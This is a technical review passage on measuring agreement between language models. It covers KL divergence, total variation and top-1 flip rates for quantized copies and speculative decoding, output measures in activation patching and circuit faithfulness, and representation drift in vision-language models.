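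In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) report that a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B lost 0.2 points of accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Only 4.84 percent of its answers changed between right and wrong, but the total variation was 0.56. This seems to contradict the ratio because the two figures measure different things. Total variation covered the whole vocabulary at the first token after the prompt, while the answers came from scoring two complete candidate sentences. Probability can move between many possible opening words without affecting which sentence scores higher. Qamar and colleagues also prove that grouping tokens into answers can never increase total variation, so a large shift over tokens may be a small one over answers.

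### Why KL divergence needs a conversion

The number of flips grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. If compression shifts every logit by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, the margin also shifts in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the number of flips grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ too. When the KL divergence is small, it depends on the squares of the logit shifts, as in the earlier approximation, so it grows as $\varepsilon^2$. Quadrupling the divergence therefore roughly doubles the number of flips.

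Felicio fitted the exponent separately for each combination of model and text and found values between 0.46 and 0.58. The rule works up to about 0.25 nats, a range that includes most 4-bit copies. Beyond that, flips increase faster. With 2-bit weights, the rule fails and nearly every top token changes.

The exponent is stable, but the coefficient varies. The fraction of tokens that changed, divided by the square root of KL, ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. A divergence of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 percent of tokens changed.

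Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01 nats, while in a second text one token in ten has 0.1 nats and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01 nats, but the second would have about a third as many flips. The mean of the square roots tracks flips much better, at 0.1 for the first text and 0.032 for the second. Solutions to mathematics problems resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Total variation avoids the problem because it is already proportional to $\varepsilon$ at each token.

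The difference matters when someone compares results from separate reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent and checked how often each measure gave the smaller value to the copy with more flips:

| Copies compared | KL divergence wrong | Total variation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
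| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence reliably ranks compressed copies of the same model on the same text. But if a matching filter used one KL threshold as its tolerance, the number of changed tokens it allowed would vary widely between texts.

### Predictions registered in advance

Felicio recorded predictions before testing the relationships on new data. In one test, eight of the original models wrote Python programs. The ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, well inside the registered range of 0.76 to 1.29. The square-root exponent also held for all eight. Three other predictions, about KL, each failed for at least half the models. One of these, that every compression method would stay within 5.5 percent of a common curve, failed for all eight. That limit was strict, since only 38 percent of the original results would have met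 it.

A further test used three models from outside the study and included copies made with working compression software, whereas most earlier copies had only simulated compression. For 37 of the 38 copies, the ratio stayed within the range that covered 95 percent of the original results. But the test also required a median ratio of at least 0.99 on code, and two models fell short, with Granite-3.3-8B at 0.987 and Mistral-Nemo-12B at 0.905. For Mistral-Nemo, total variation overstated flips by about 10 percent. Felicio also used the ratio from one kind of text to predict flips in another. The median error was 10 to 16 percent with total variation and 34 to 53 percent with KL. The ratio is a good approximation, but it can be wrong by a tenth or more on an unfamiliar model.

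### Speculative decoding: a use for exact agreement

For some software, it matters exactly how often two models agree. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a larger target model checks them in one pass, which is faster than having the target produce them one at a time. *TVP* (2026) gives the rules for accepting a proposed token, which depend on how the target chooses its tokens.

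Under sampling, let $p$ be the target's distribution and $q$ the draft's. The draft proposes token $v$ with probability $q(v)$, and the software accepts it with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$. The overall chance of acceptance is

$$\sum_v q(v)\min\left(1,\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right) = \sum_v \min(p(v),q(v)) = 1 - \text{TV}(p,q)$$

After rejecting a token, the software draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model gave less probability than the target model did, in proportion to the difference. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the resulting tokens follow the target model's distribution exactly.

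Under greedy decoding, the software accepts a proposed token only if it is the target model's most likely token, so the rest of the distribution doesn't affect acceptance.

The earlier example shows how much the results of the two rules can differ. Suppose the target has prompt A's distribution and two drafts have B's and D's. Both drafts have a total variation distance of 0.20 from the target, so under sampling the software accepts 80 percent of the proposals from either. Under greedy decoding, it accepts every proposal from the draft with B's distribution, whose top token is "yes" like A's, and none from the draft with D's, whose top token is "no".

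Averaged over many positions, the two acceptance rates are close because the flip rate and total variation are close. Felicio measured total variation on fixed text for 12 pairs of target and draft models, then ran greedy speculative decoding in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The acceptance rates predicted from total variation were off by 1.1 to 2.4 percent on average. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5 to 5.1 percent on mathematics and 18 to 22 percent on code.

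Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use the sampling rule to define when a compressed model is as good as the original. Their expected acceptance rate is one minus the average total variation, and they usually require at least 0.99. Even without a draft model, a rate of 0.99 means that the two models produce the same token 99 percent of the time when their random draws are linked to make them agree as often as possible.

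One of their results fits poorly with Felicio's ratio. A copy of Qwen3-8B with an acceptance rate of 0.99 has a total variation of about 0.01, but its top token differed from the original's at 1.9 percent of 6,531 positions across 15 prompts, which would give a ratio of about 1.9. The most likely reason is that the two figures come from different texts, whereas Felicio's ratio applies when both are measured at the same positions.

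### Whether the changes help or hurt

A compressed copy can differ from the original without being worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the amount of change from its effect. If a benchmark has $N$ questions, a copy changes correctness on $V$ of them, and a fraction $f$ of those changes are improvements, then

$$\text{change in score} = \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

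Suppose compressing a model changes whether 100 of its 1,000 answers are correct. Its score stays the same if 50 of those 100 go from wrong to right, and falls by two percentage points if only 40 do.

Researchers tested 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on coding, mathematics, instruction following and other tasks. Across all copies, those with higher KL divergence from the original model tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among copies close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. In this group, KL still correlated with the number of changed outcomes (0.94 and 0.55), but had no clear relationship with the share of those changes that were improvements. One Qwen copy with a divergence of 0.050 nats scored 0.731, while another with 0.008 nats scored 0.724.

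The way they chose this group weakens the evidence. They set the KL cutoffs, 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, at levels below which the correlation was not significant. They then repeated the analysis on copies that kept at least 99 percent of the original's score, with similar results. But this also selects copies by outcome, which leaves little variation in score for KL to explain and would make a real relationship look weaker. The samples are also small. For the 17 Qwen copies below the cutoff, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.53 to 0.54, so a useful correlation could have gone undetected.

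Helcig and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. All six kept their original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01 nats. Above that level, accuracy began to fall, first in mathematics and code.

The two teams agree that a copy with a very small KL divergence from the original performs about as well as the original, and that a copy with a large divergence performs worse. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL can't rank copies below 0.01, as we would expect if accuracy is flat there. The teams disagree about the range just above 0.01. Helcig and colleagues describe a roughly linear fall in accuracy as KL rises, as long as accuracy stays near the original's level, and they use one measurement to predict how much compression a model can tolerate. Nikolić and colleagues detected no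 such trend in a similar range.

Benchmark noise, which Helcig and colleagues put at about 1 percent between runs of the same model, could hide a real but shallow decline. When they compared two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.3-70B, the copy with a divergence of 0.015 nats kept 99.5 percent of the original's accuracy, and the one with 0.024 kept 99.9 percent. The slope also depends on how the damage arises. In Felicio's study, two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

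The 0.01 threshold is therefore hard to apply in another setting. Helcig and colleagues calculated KL from only the ten most likely tokens, whereas Nikolić and colleagues took their main measurements over the full vocabulary on Wikipedia text. Even if KL were calculated the same way, the same value would correspond to different numbers of flips on different texts.

### Fixed text and hidden processing

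Teacher forcing measures which token a copy would choose at each position of a text it may not have written. When the copy generates its own text, a changed token becomes part of its input, and the flip rate doesn't determine how far the texts diverge. Flips also cluster. In a separate experiment on 43 pairs of models, Felicio found that treating flips as independent overestimated acceptance in speculative decoding for every pair, by about two percentage points.

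Helcig and colleagues let Qwen3-8B and its compressed copies run freely on 1,319 mathematics problems, three times each. A uniform 4-bit copy answered 94.6 percent correctly, compared with 94.1 percent for the original, but wrote 2.9 percent more reasoning before its answers. The copy with an acceptance rate of 0.99 wrote no more than the original. Comparing only final answers would have missed a small change in how the uniform copy reached them, at least in its written reasoning.

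We can infer even less about hidden states from flip rates and divergences. If a compressed copy keeps all its layers, its hidden states can be compared directly with the original's, but these metrics compare only outputs. A small KL divergence puts no useful limit on how far the final hidden states have moved.

Felicio's supplementary tests examined routing in two mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer routes a token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The 4-bit copies used a different set of experts from the originals in 40 to 57 percent of routing choices, counted over layers and positions. Forcing the copies to use the original's experts and weightings removed only 7 to 15 percent of the flips, so much of the rerouting seems to have had little effect on the top token. But swapping one expert out of eight counts as a different set, and many of the choices were near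 ties, so the change in computation may often have been slight.

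## Patching and circuit experiments: how the output measure changes which parts seem to matter

Activation patching changes one part of a network at a time, by copying an internal value from one run into another. This can help show which part produces an answer. Comparing a compressed model with its original can't, because compression changes most of the network at once. In patching, a part seems to matter if copying its value restores the first run's output, so the results depend on how the researcher decides whether the output has been restored.

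### A patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output, which should favor "Rome".
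3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark. The component may be a feed-forward layer or an attention head, which is one of several units in an attention layer. Repeating the third run for every component shows where patches have an effect.

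The map covers only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts need a city as the next word, so a component that makes the model name a city has nearly the same value in both runs. Patching it therefore changes little.

### Four measures of a restored output

The simplest measure is top-1: whether "Paris" becomes the most likely token. Zhang and Nanda compare three others. The probability measure is the rise in the probability of "Paris" between the corrupted and patched runs. The KL measure is the fall in KL divergence from the clean run's distribution. Logit difference uses the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", $\text{LD} = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$, and gives the share of the lost lead that the patch restores:

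$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The measures can disagree even in a vocabulary of three tokens. The logits in this example are invented:

| Run | Logits of "Paris", "Rome", "the" | Top token | Probability of "Paris" | Logit difference restored | KL from clean run (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4, 0, 2 | Paris | 0.87 | 100% | 0 |
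| Corrupted | 0, 4, 2 | Rome | 0.02 | 0% | 3.40 |
| Patch raises "Paris" by 3 | 3, 4, 2 | Rome | 0.24 | 37.5% | 1.07 |
| Patch lowers "Rome" by 3 | 0, 1, 2 | the | 0.09 | 37.5% | 1.72 |
| Patch moves both by 2.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 2 | Paris | 0.51 | 62.5% | 0.31 |

Only the last patch has any effect on the top-1 measure. Raising the "Paris" logit and lowering the "Rome" logit get the same score on logit difference, but raising "Paris" adds three times as much probability to "Paris" as lowering "Rome" does.

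Some experiments report two measures for this reason. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) records whether a patch gives the correct option the highest logit of the four, and how that logit changes relative to the average of all four. The second measure detects components that help by lowering the logits of the wrong options.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust logit difference most, because components add to a model's logits and the measure scores each component in proportion to what it adds. They note that adding 2 to a logit could raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But logit difference can also improve when a patch only damages the model. In the example, a patch that made every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely would restore 50 percent of the logit difference, although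 the output would no longer favor either city over any other token. KL divergence from the clean run would reveal the damage by rising to about 10 nats.

### Components that work together

A researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see which components break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can find different components. If the answer needs both components A and B, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking only one has no effect.

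A top-1 measure can make components appear to depend on each other when their effects simply add up. Suppose "Paris" trails "Rome" by 4 logits, and patching any one of three components narrows the gap by 1.5. Patching one or two of them doesn't change the top token, but patching all three does. Logit difference shows the same 1.5-logit effect for each component.

Some heads act as backups when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. The top token can then stay the same even though a different part of the network produces it. A researcher who looked only at the top token would conclude that the original head did nothing, but the logit difference would still show the missing 30 percent or so.

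### Which part of a landmark's name matters

Zhang and Nanda compared output measures on five kinds of task: recalling facts, identifying who receives an object in a sentence, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and doing arithmetic. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

For facts, they used 145 pairs of prompts with GPT-2 XL, which completed 49 percent of them correctly. They were re-examining the 2022 causal-tracing result that the PRISM study later questioned, which pointed to feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. They restored five neighboring layers at a time, at every token position, then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

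| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped it for a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Within each row, only the scoring differs. After a swap, the last token has a much larger effect than the middle tokens when scored by probability, but only a slightly larger one when scored by logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens have the larger effect when scored by logit difference. A likely reason is that the probability of "Paris" rises slowly while "Paris" is far behind and quickly once it is close, so scoring by probability gives patches with large effects a disproportionate share of the total.

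Zhang and Nanda found that the way they corrupted the prompt mattered too. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects, whichever measure they used. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in normal use. They also found that the peak effect of restoring several layers together was typically at least 20 percent larger than the sum of the separate effects. A high score for a group of layers therefore doesn't mean that any one of them has a large effect.

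### Heads that lower the right answer

In the recipient task, GPT-2 small reads a prompt such as "John and Mary went out. John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved, including two that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", then restored the original output of one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

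Logit difference and KL detected both harmful heads, but probability detected only one. In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no head could score lower than −0.03. The detection limit was −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither harmful head, but logit difference could still detect them.

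Apart from that one head, probability and logit difference detected the same number of heads in every category. More seriously, each missed two of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead of the repeated one, nearly all the techniques found all three, so the choice of prompt mattered more for these heads than the choice of measure.

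### Half the lead gone, few answers changed

A patch can also replace just one direction in a hidden vector. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the vectors in two runs and $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched vector is

$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

This gives $h_B$ the same component along $v$ as $h_A$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied such patches to the recipient task. Each pair of prompts differed only in which name came first. An optimizer searched for a direction that would make GPT-2 small act as if the names had traded places, and so choose the wrong one. They measured how much of the right name's lead the patch removed, and how often the wrong name became the top token:

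| What the patch replaced | Lead removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction found in that hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The second row shows why the measures diverge. The right name normally leads by about 3.5 logits. Removing 46.7 percent of that lead leaves about 1.9 logits, so the right name is still more than six times as likely as the wrong one. The answer changes only on prompts where the lead is small or the effect is unusually large.

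Makelov and colleagues argue that logit difference is the better measure here because several components usually contribute to an answer. Three components that each removed half the lead would together reliably change the answer, yet each alone would score near zero on the top-1 measure. But an average logit difference can overstate how often answers change. A direction they calculated without an optimizer removed 111.5 percent of the lead on average but changed only 45.1 percent of answers. An average above 100 percent can come from large effects on a minority of prompts.

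### Interchange intervention accuracy

These swaps can test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that it stores a variable $V$, such as which name came first, in some part $H$ of its hidden state. The researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source, and sets the variable in the algorithm to its value for the source, leaving the rest of the base input unchanged. The matching change in the network is to replace $H$ with its value from the source run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

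$$\text{accuracy} = P\Big(\arg\max_t\, p_{H \leftarrow \text{source}}(t \mid \text{base}) = f_{V \leftarrow \text{source}}(\text{base})\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the algorithm's answer after the change, and $p$ is the network's next-token distribution after the swap. The last column of the table above shows this score for the name-order hypothesis.

The top-1 criterion suits algorithms that name one answer and give no probabilities. But a swap that gives the expected token a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one that gives it 0.99, and the score doesn't measure the probabilities of other tokens. It also covers only the next answer, so it doesn't change if the swap damages something the model uses two sentences later.

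The choice of inputs affects what a given score means. If the variable has the same value in the base and source for half the pairs, the expected answer doesn't change for those pairs, so a patch that does nothing would score about 50 percent on a network that normally answers correctly. Makelov and colleagues avoided this by using only pairs that differed in name order.

A perfect score can also come from a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden numbers:

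$$h = (x,\,0,\,x) \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal travels through $h_3$, since $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is always zero. Suppose we patch the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which does not change $h_3$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the correct output for input 5, but it does so through $h_2$, which the network never uses without the patch.

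This works for every pair of inputs, so a stricter comparison of outputs wouldn't expose the detour, and the evidence has to come from inside the network. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the feed-forward direction that can't affect the output. The share of the lead that the patch removed fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent, though it should have hardly changed if the direction were part of the normal mechanism. The first row of the table also suggests a problem, because replacing the entire layer didn't push the answer toward the wrong name at all.

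Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the three hidden numbers in the tiny network can make the supposed detour look like the main route, so the distinction between the two is less clear than it first looks. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, which gives a better reason to regard one route as the real one.

### When the measures agree

The choice of measure doesn't always change the result. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how training teaches a model to follow instructions. They copied either internal values or the weights of single components from an instruction-trained model into its counterpart without that training. They measured both the similarity between a hidden state and a direction associated with following the instruction, and the KL divergence between the patched model's next-token distribution and the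 instruction-trained model's.

On a task that required answers in capital letters, the two measures ranked nearly the same components of Llama-3.1-8B highest, with most of the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons on both lists. This is reassuring, but the detailed comparison covers only one model and one task. Both measures are also continuous, so neither jumps at a threshold as top-1 scores do, and one describes an internal state instead of an output. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a top-1 match and a distribution match would select the same components.

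In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the choice of what to move made a larger difference. Moving internal values mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while moving weights mainly identified neurons in early layers. The two lists had little in common, even though both were scored the same way. The researchers suggest that early neurons create the instruction signal and later heads pass it on.

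### Circuits and their faithfulness

A circuit is a set of components, and sometimes the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a task. Its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's behavior on that task. To measure faithfulness, researchers usually run the model while ablating everything outside the circuit, which means replacing it with values that carry no information about the particular input. These values can be zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from a different prompt.

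The best-known circuit is the one for the recipient task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable ablation choices. They ablated connections instead of whole components, used values from another prompt instead of averages, and ablated every token position instead of specific ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favors the right name by more than the full model does. Others gave negative scores, meaning that it favors the wrong name. The version that best fits the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 percent.

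The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. The original study averaged them over all prompts, then expressed the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. For example, suppose the right name leads by 1 and 5 logits on two prompts in the full model, and by 3 and 4 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 3.5/3, or 117 percent. The percentages for the separate prompts are 300 and 80, which average 190 percent.

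The average also doesn't show how widely scores varied between prompts. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's lead on them was close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Matching the average logit difference is a looser standard than matching the top token on every prompt, because a large lead on one prompt can offset a wrong answer on another.

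Miller and colleagues don't think there is always one correct ablation method, because the method partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a small transformer whose weights implement a known program, which reports at each position what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries each token's position to an attention head. The positions are the same for every input of a given length, so replacing them with the values from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing them with zeros removes the information, and the connection becomes essential.

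An earlier benchmark had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit. Three automated search methods that ablate with values from other inputs, or approximate doing so, had not fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues adjusted the reference circuit for this kind of ablation and let all three methods test individual connections, every method recovered it perfectly. A search method's low score may therefore reflect only a mismatch between how the method tests the model and how the benchmark defined the correct circuit.

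### Scores that favor the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also reproduces the model's answers better. They compared circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would have an advantage. On one set of 100 prompts, they scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its output distribution and the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, except in a task about choosing a later year, where they counted valid years.

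The circuits came from four automated search methods and covered four tasks in ordinary pretrained models. KL favored the circuit with worse answers in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the search method. Across all four methods, its error rate was 18.0 percent, only slightly higher than the rates for probability difference (17.6 percent) and logit difference (16.4 percent). All three measures favored the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, which covered three kinds of ablation, so agreement between them didn't guarantee a good choice.

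This result arises partly because the comparison uses two definitions of sameness. KL measures how closely the output distributions match, while the answer test mostly checks for a top-1 match. The two can disagree, as prompts B and D showed and as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so some of these errors would remain even with perfect measurements.

Many of the errors are also small. With replacement values taken from other prompts, the higher-ranked circuit gave 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points fewer matching or valid answers on average, depending on the search method, or only one or two answers across 100 test prompts. The losses can be much larger with other kinds of ablation. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits for the year task by editing a published one. When they replaced values outside the circuit with zeros, KL ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4 percent of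 pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points, which is too large to come from a few near ties.

For the circuits from automated searches, the ablation method mattered more than the measure. KL's error rate was 18.0 percent when the replacement values came from other prompts, 27.6 percent when they were averages, and 41.2 percent when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues think that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the changed inputs, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well.

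To test this, the researchers took 100 pairs that KL had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original values outside the circuits. In 96 cases, some choice of values corrected the ranking on both sets. But the search allowed up to 50 attempts per case, and restoring most of the values outside a circuit makes any circuit run more like the full model. The stronger evidence is that 60 cases needed only about 5 percent of the restorable groups of connections. This shows that the replacement values contribute to the errors, but not how much of the overall error rate they explain. The test of answers also relied on ablated runs, so it doesn't show the mechanism directly either.

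### Replacement models

Some researchers look for circuits in a replacement model. To build it, they train sparse features, units of which only a few are active at once, to imitate the original model's feed-forward layers, then swap them in for those layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the replacement for an 18-layer model had the same top token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. KL divergence shows how serious the mismatches are, which that figure doesn't. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the replacement reverses them, the top token changes but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. Researchers can also compare loss, the average negative log-probability of the token that came next. Loss shows whether the replacement predicts text as well as the original, but two models can have the same loss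 and make different mistakes. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the replacement's output exactly equal to the original's. Because the correction terms guarantee this match, it can't be used to measure how much of the computation the features explain.

### Many explanations of one behavior

Even a circuit that reproduces the output perfectly may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute logical functions such as exclusive-or, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They tried two common strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting from an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

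Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the swap tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

Exclusive-or shows how algorithms with the same output can differ internally. One algorithm checks whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either is true. Both output 0 for the inputs 00 and 11, but the intermediate values for these two inputs differ in the first algorithm and match in the second. Whether the two inputs receive the same internal processing therefore depends on which algorithm is used, even though both compute the function correctly.

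Swapping intermediate values can rule out some descriptions. If a researcher gives the first algorithm the input 11 and changes the intermediate value "both are 1" to false, the output becomes 1. The second algorithm has no such value. But a network with spare hidden units may contain directions that fit either algorithm, much as the copying network has two directions that carry its input to the output.

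These networks are tiny, and a two-bit function has only four possible inputs, so the number of competing explanations may not carry over to language models. A task with more varied inputs could rule out more of them. Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the network. On that view, two circuits can both be useful, but neither would be enough to show that two runs with the same output used the same internal process.

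## Hidden states compared when an altered input gets the same answer

Instead of patching hidden states, researchers can alter the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, check that the answer stays the same, and measure how far the hidden state moved, a distance known as representation drift. The alteration may be a new wording, a translation or a small change to a picture. One common measure of drift is the cosine distance

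$$1 - \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

which is 0 when the two hidden states point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

Rewording an input inevitably shifts the hidden state somewhat, because the state has to encode the new wording. The answer can stay the same because a wide range of hidden states produces the same top token. It is hard to decide when the shift is large enough, or of the right kind, to suggest that the model processed the two inputs differently.

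### Pictures that are shifted, rotated and written on

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their main results are for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEEDBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. They made about two dozen altered versions of each image and counted a flip whenever a different option became the most probable. The last column of the table gives the average drift as a percentage of the average distance between unrelated images.

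| Alteration | Altered versions that flipped | Pictures that flipped at least once | Drift relative to unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift sideways by up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 16.8% | 4.1% |
| Pad or crop by up to 16 pixels | 6.5% | 16.9% | 4.6% |
| Rescale | 7.9% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Rescale and pad | 8.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| Rotate by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Add text such as "Answer is B" | 19.2% | 23.9% | 77.7% |

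At least one alteration changed the answer for 37.6 percent of pictures. But each picture had many altered versions, and only 7.9 percent of all altered versions changed the answer. A few of these changes may have been correct, since rotating a picture can change which object is on the left. But blurring, which doesn't move anything in the picture, changed 8.0 percent of answers on a separate set of 100 pictures.

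The text overlays always named an option that the model had not chosen, so the model had to ignore a misleading instruction to keep its answer. A box of random characters changed 6.4 percent of answers and an empty box changed 4.3 percent, so most of the effect came from the meaning of the text.

The overlays also caused by far the most drift, with an average cosine distance of 0.177, compared with 0.228 between unrelated pictures. Wani and colleagues conclude that a picture's hidden state can move toward regions that unrelated pictures normally occupy while the answer stays the same.

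### Drift behind unchanged answers

The drift figures are averages over all altered versions. Wani and colleagues don't report drift separately for unchanged answers, so the 77.7 percent includes cases where the answer flipped. Their flip rate still allows a rough estimate. With 19.2 percent of answers flipping, the averages must satisfy

$$0.177 = 0.808\,d_{\text{same}} + 0.192\,d_{\text{flip}}$$

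If the flipped cases moved as far as the distance between unrelated pictures, the cases with unchanged answers moved 0.165 on average, or 72 percent of that distance. If the flipped cases moved twice that distance, the unchanged cases moved 49 percent of it. For the unchanged cases not to have moved at all, the flipped cases would have to have moved 0.92 on average, four times the distance between unrelated pictures. So flips alone are unlikely to explain the drift, but it is uncertain how much drift occurs when the answer stays the same.

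A more serious problem is that Wani and colleagues measured the flips and the drift on different outputs. They counted flips by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. For the drift in the table, they let the model answer in its own words and averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens. If the model wrote "a dog" for one version and "The animal is a dog" for the other, some of the drift would come from the difference in wording.

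Wani and colleagues recognize this and say they base their conclusions on other positions, including the last token before the answer. When the prompt listed the options, the average cosine distance at that last token was 0.082 for text overlays and 0.005 for sideways shifts. But for this model, their comparison with unrelated pictures uses freely written answers, so we can't tell whether 0.082 is large.

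The near-overlap with unrelated pictures also did not appear in a second model, Gemma-3-4B. Text overlays moved that model's hidden states for free answers only 18 percent of the distance between unrelated pictures, slightly less than rotation did. A box of random characters moved them 15 percent, so much of the drift in this model seems to come from the presence of writing in the picture, regardless of its content.

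One internal measure, Dirichlet energy, can be compared between cases where the answer flipped and cases where it stayed the same. Vision-language models divide a picture into patches, and Dirichlet energy adds up the squared differences between the vectors of neighboring patches. In Qwen3-VL-2B, text overlays lowered it by an average of 33.9 over all cases and 34.3 over flipped cases, which implies a drop of about 33.8 where the answer stayed the same. The encoding of the picture therefore changed about as much whether or not the answer did. This is good evidence that hidden states changed even when the answer didn't, but the overlay changed the picture itself, and a vision model should encode that.

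### Removing shifts that all questions share

Changing a question's format can cause large drift that has little to do with the particular question. Suppose that translating a question into French adds the same vector, ten units long, to every hidden state, and that the states for two different facts are typically two units apart. Each state then drifts five times the typical distance between facts, but the states keep the same arrangement relative to one another. A later layer could subtract the added vector and process the result as it would the original state.

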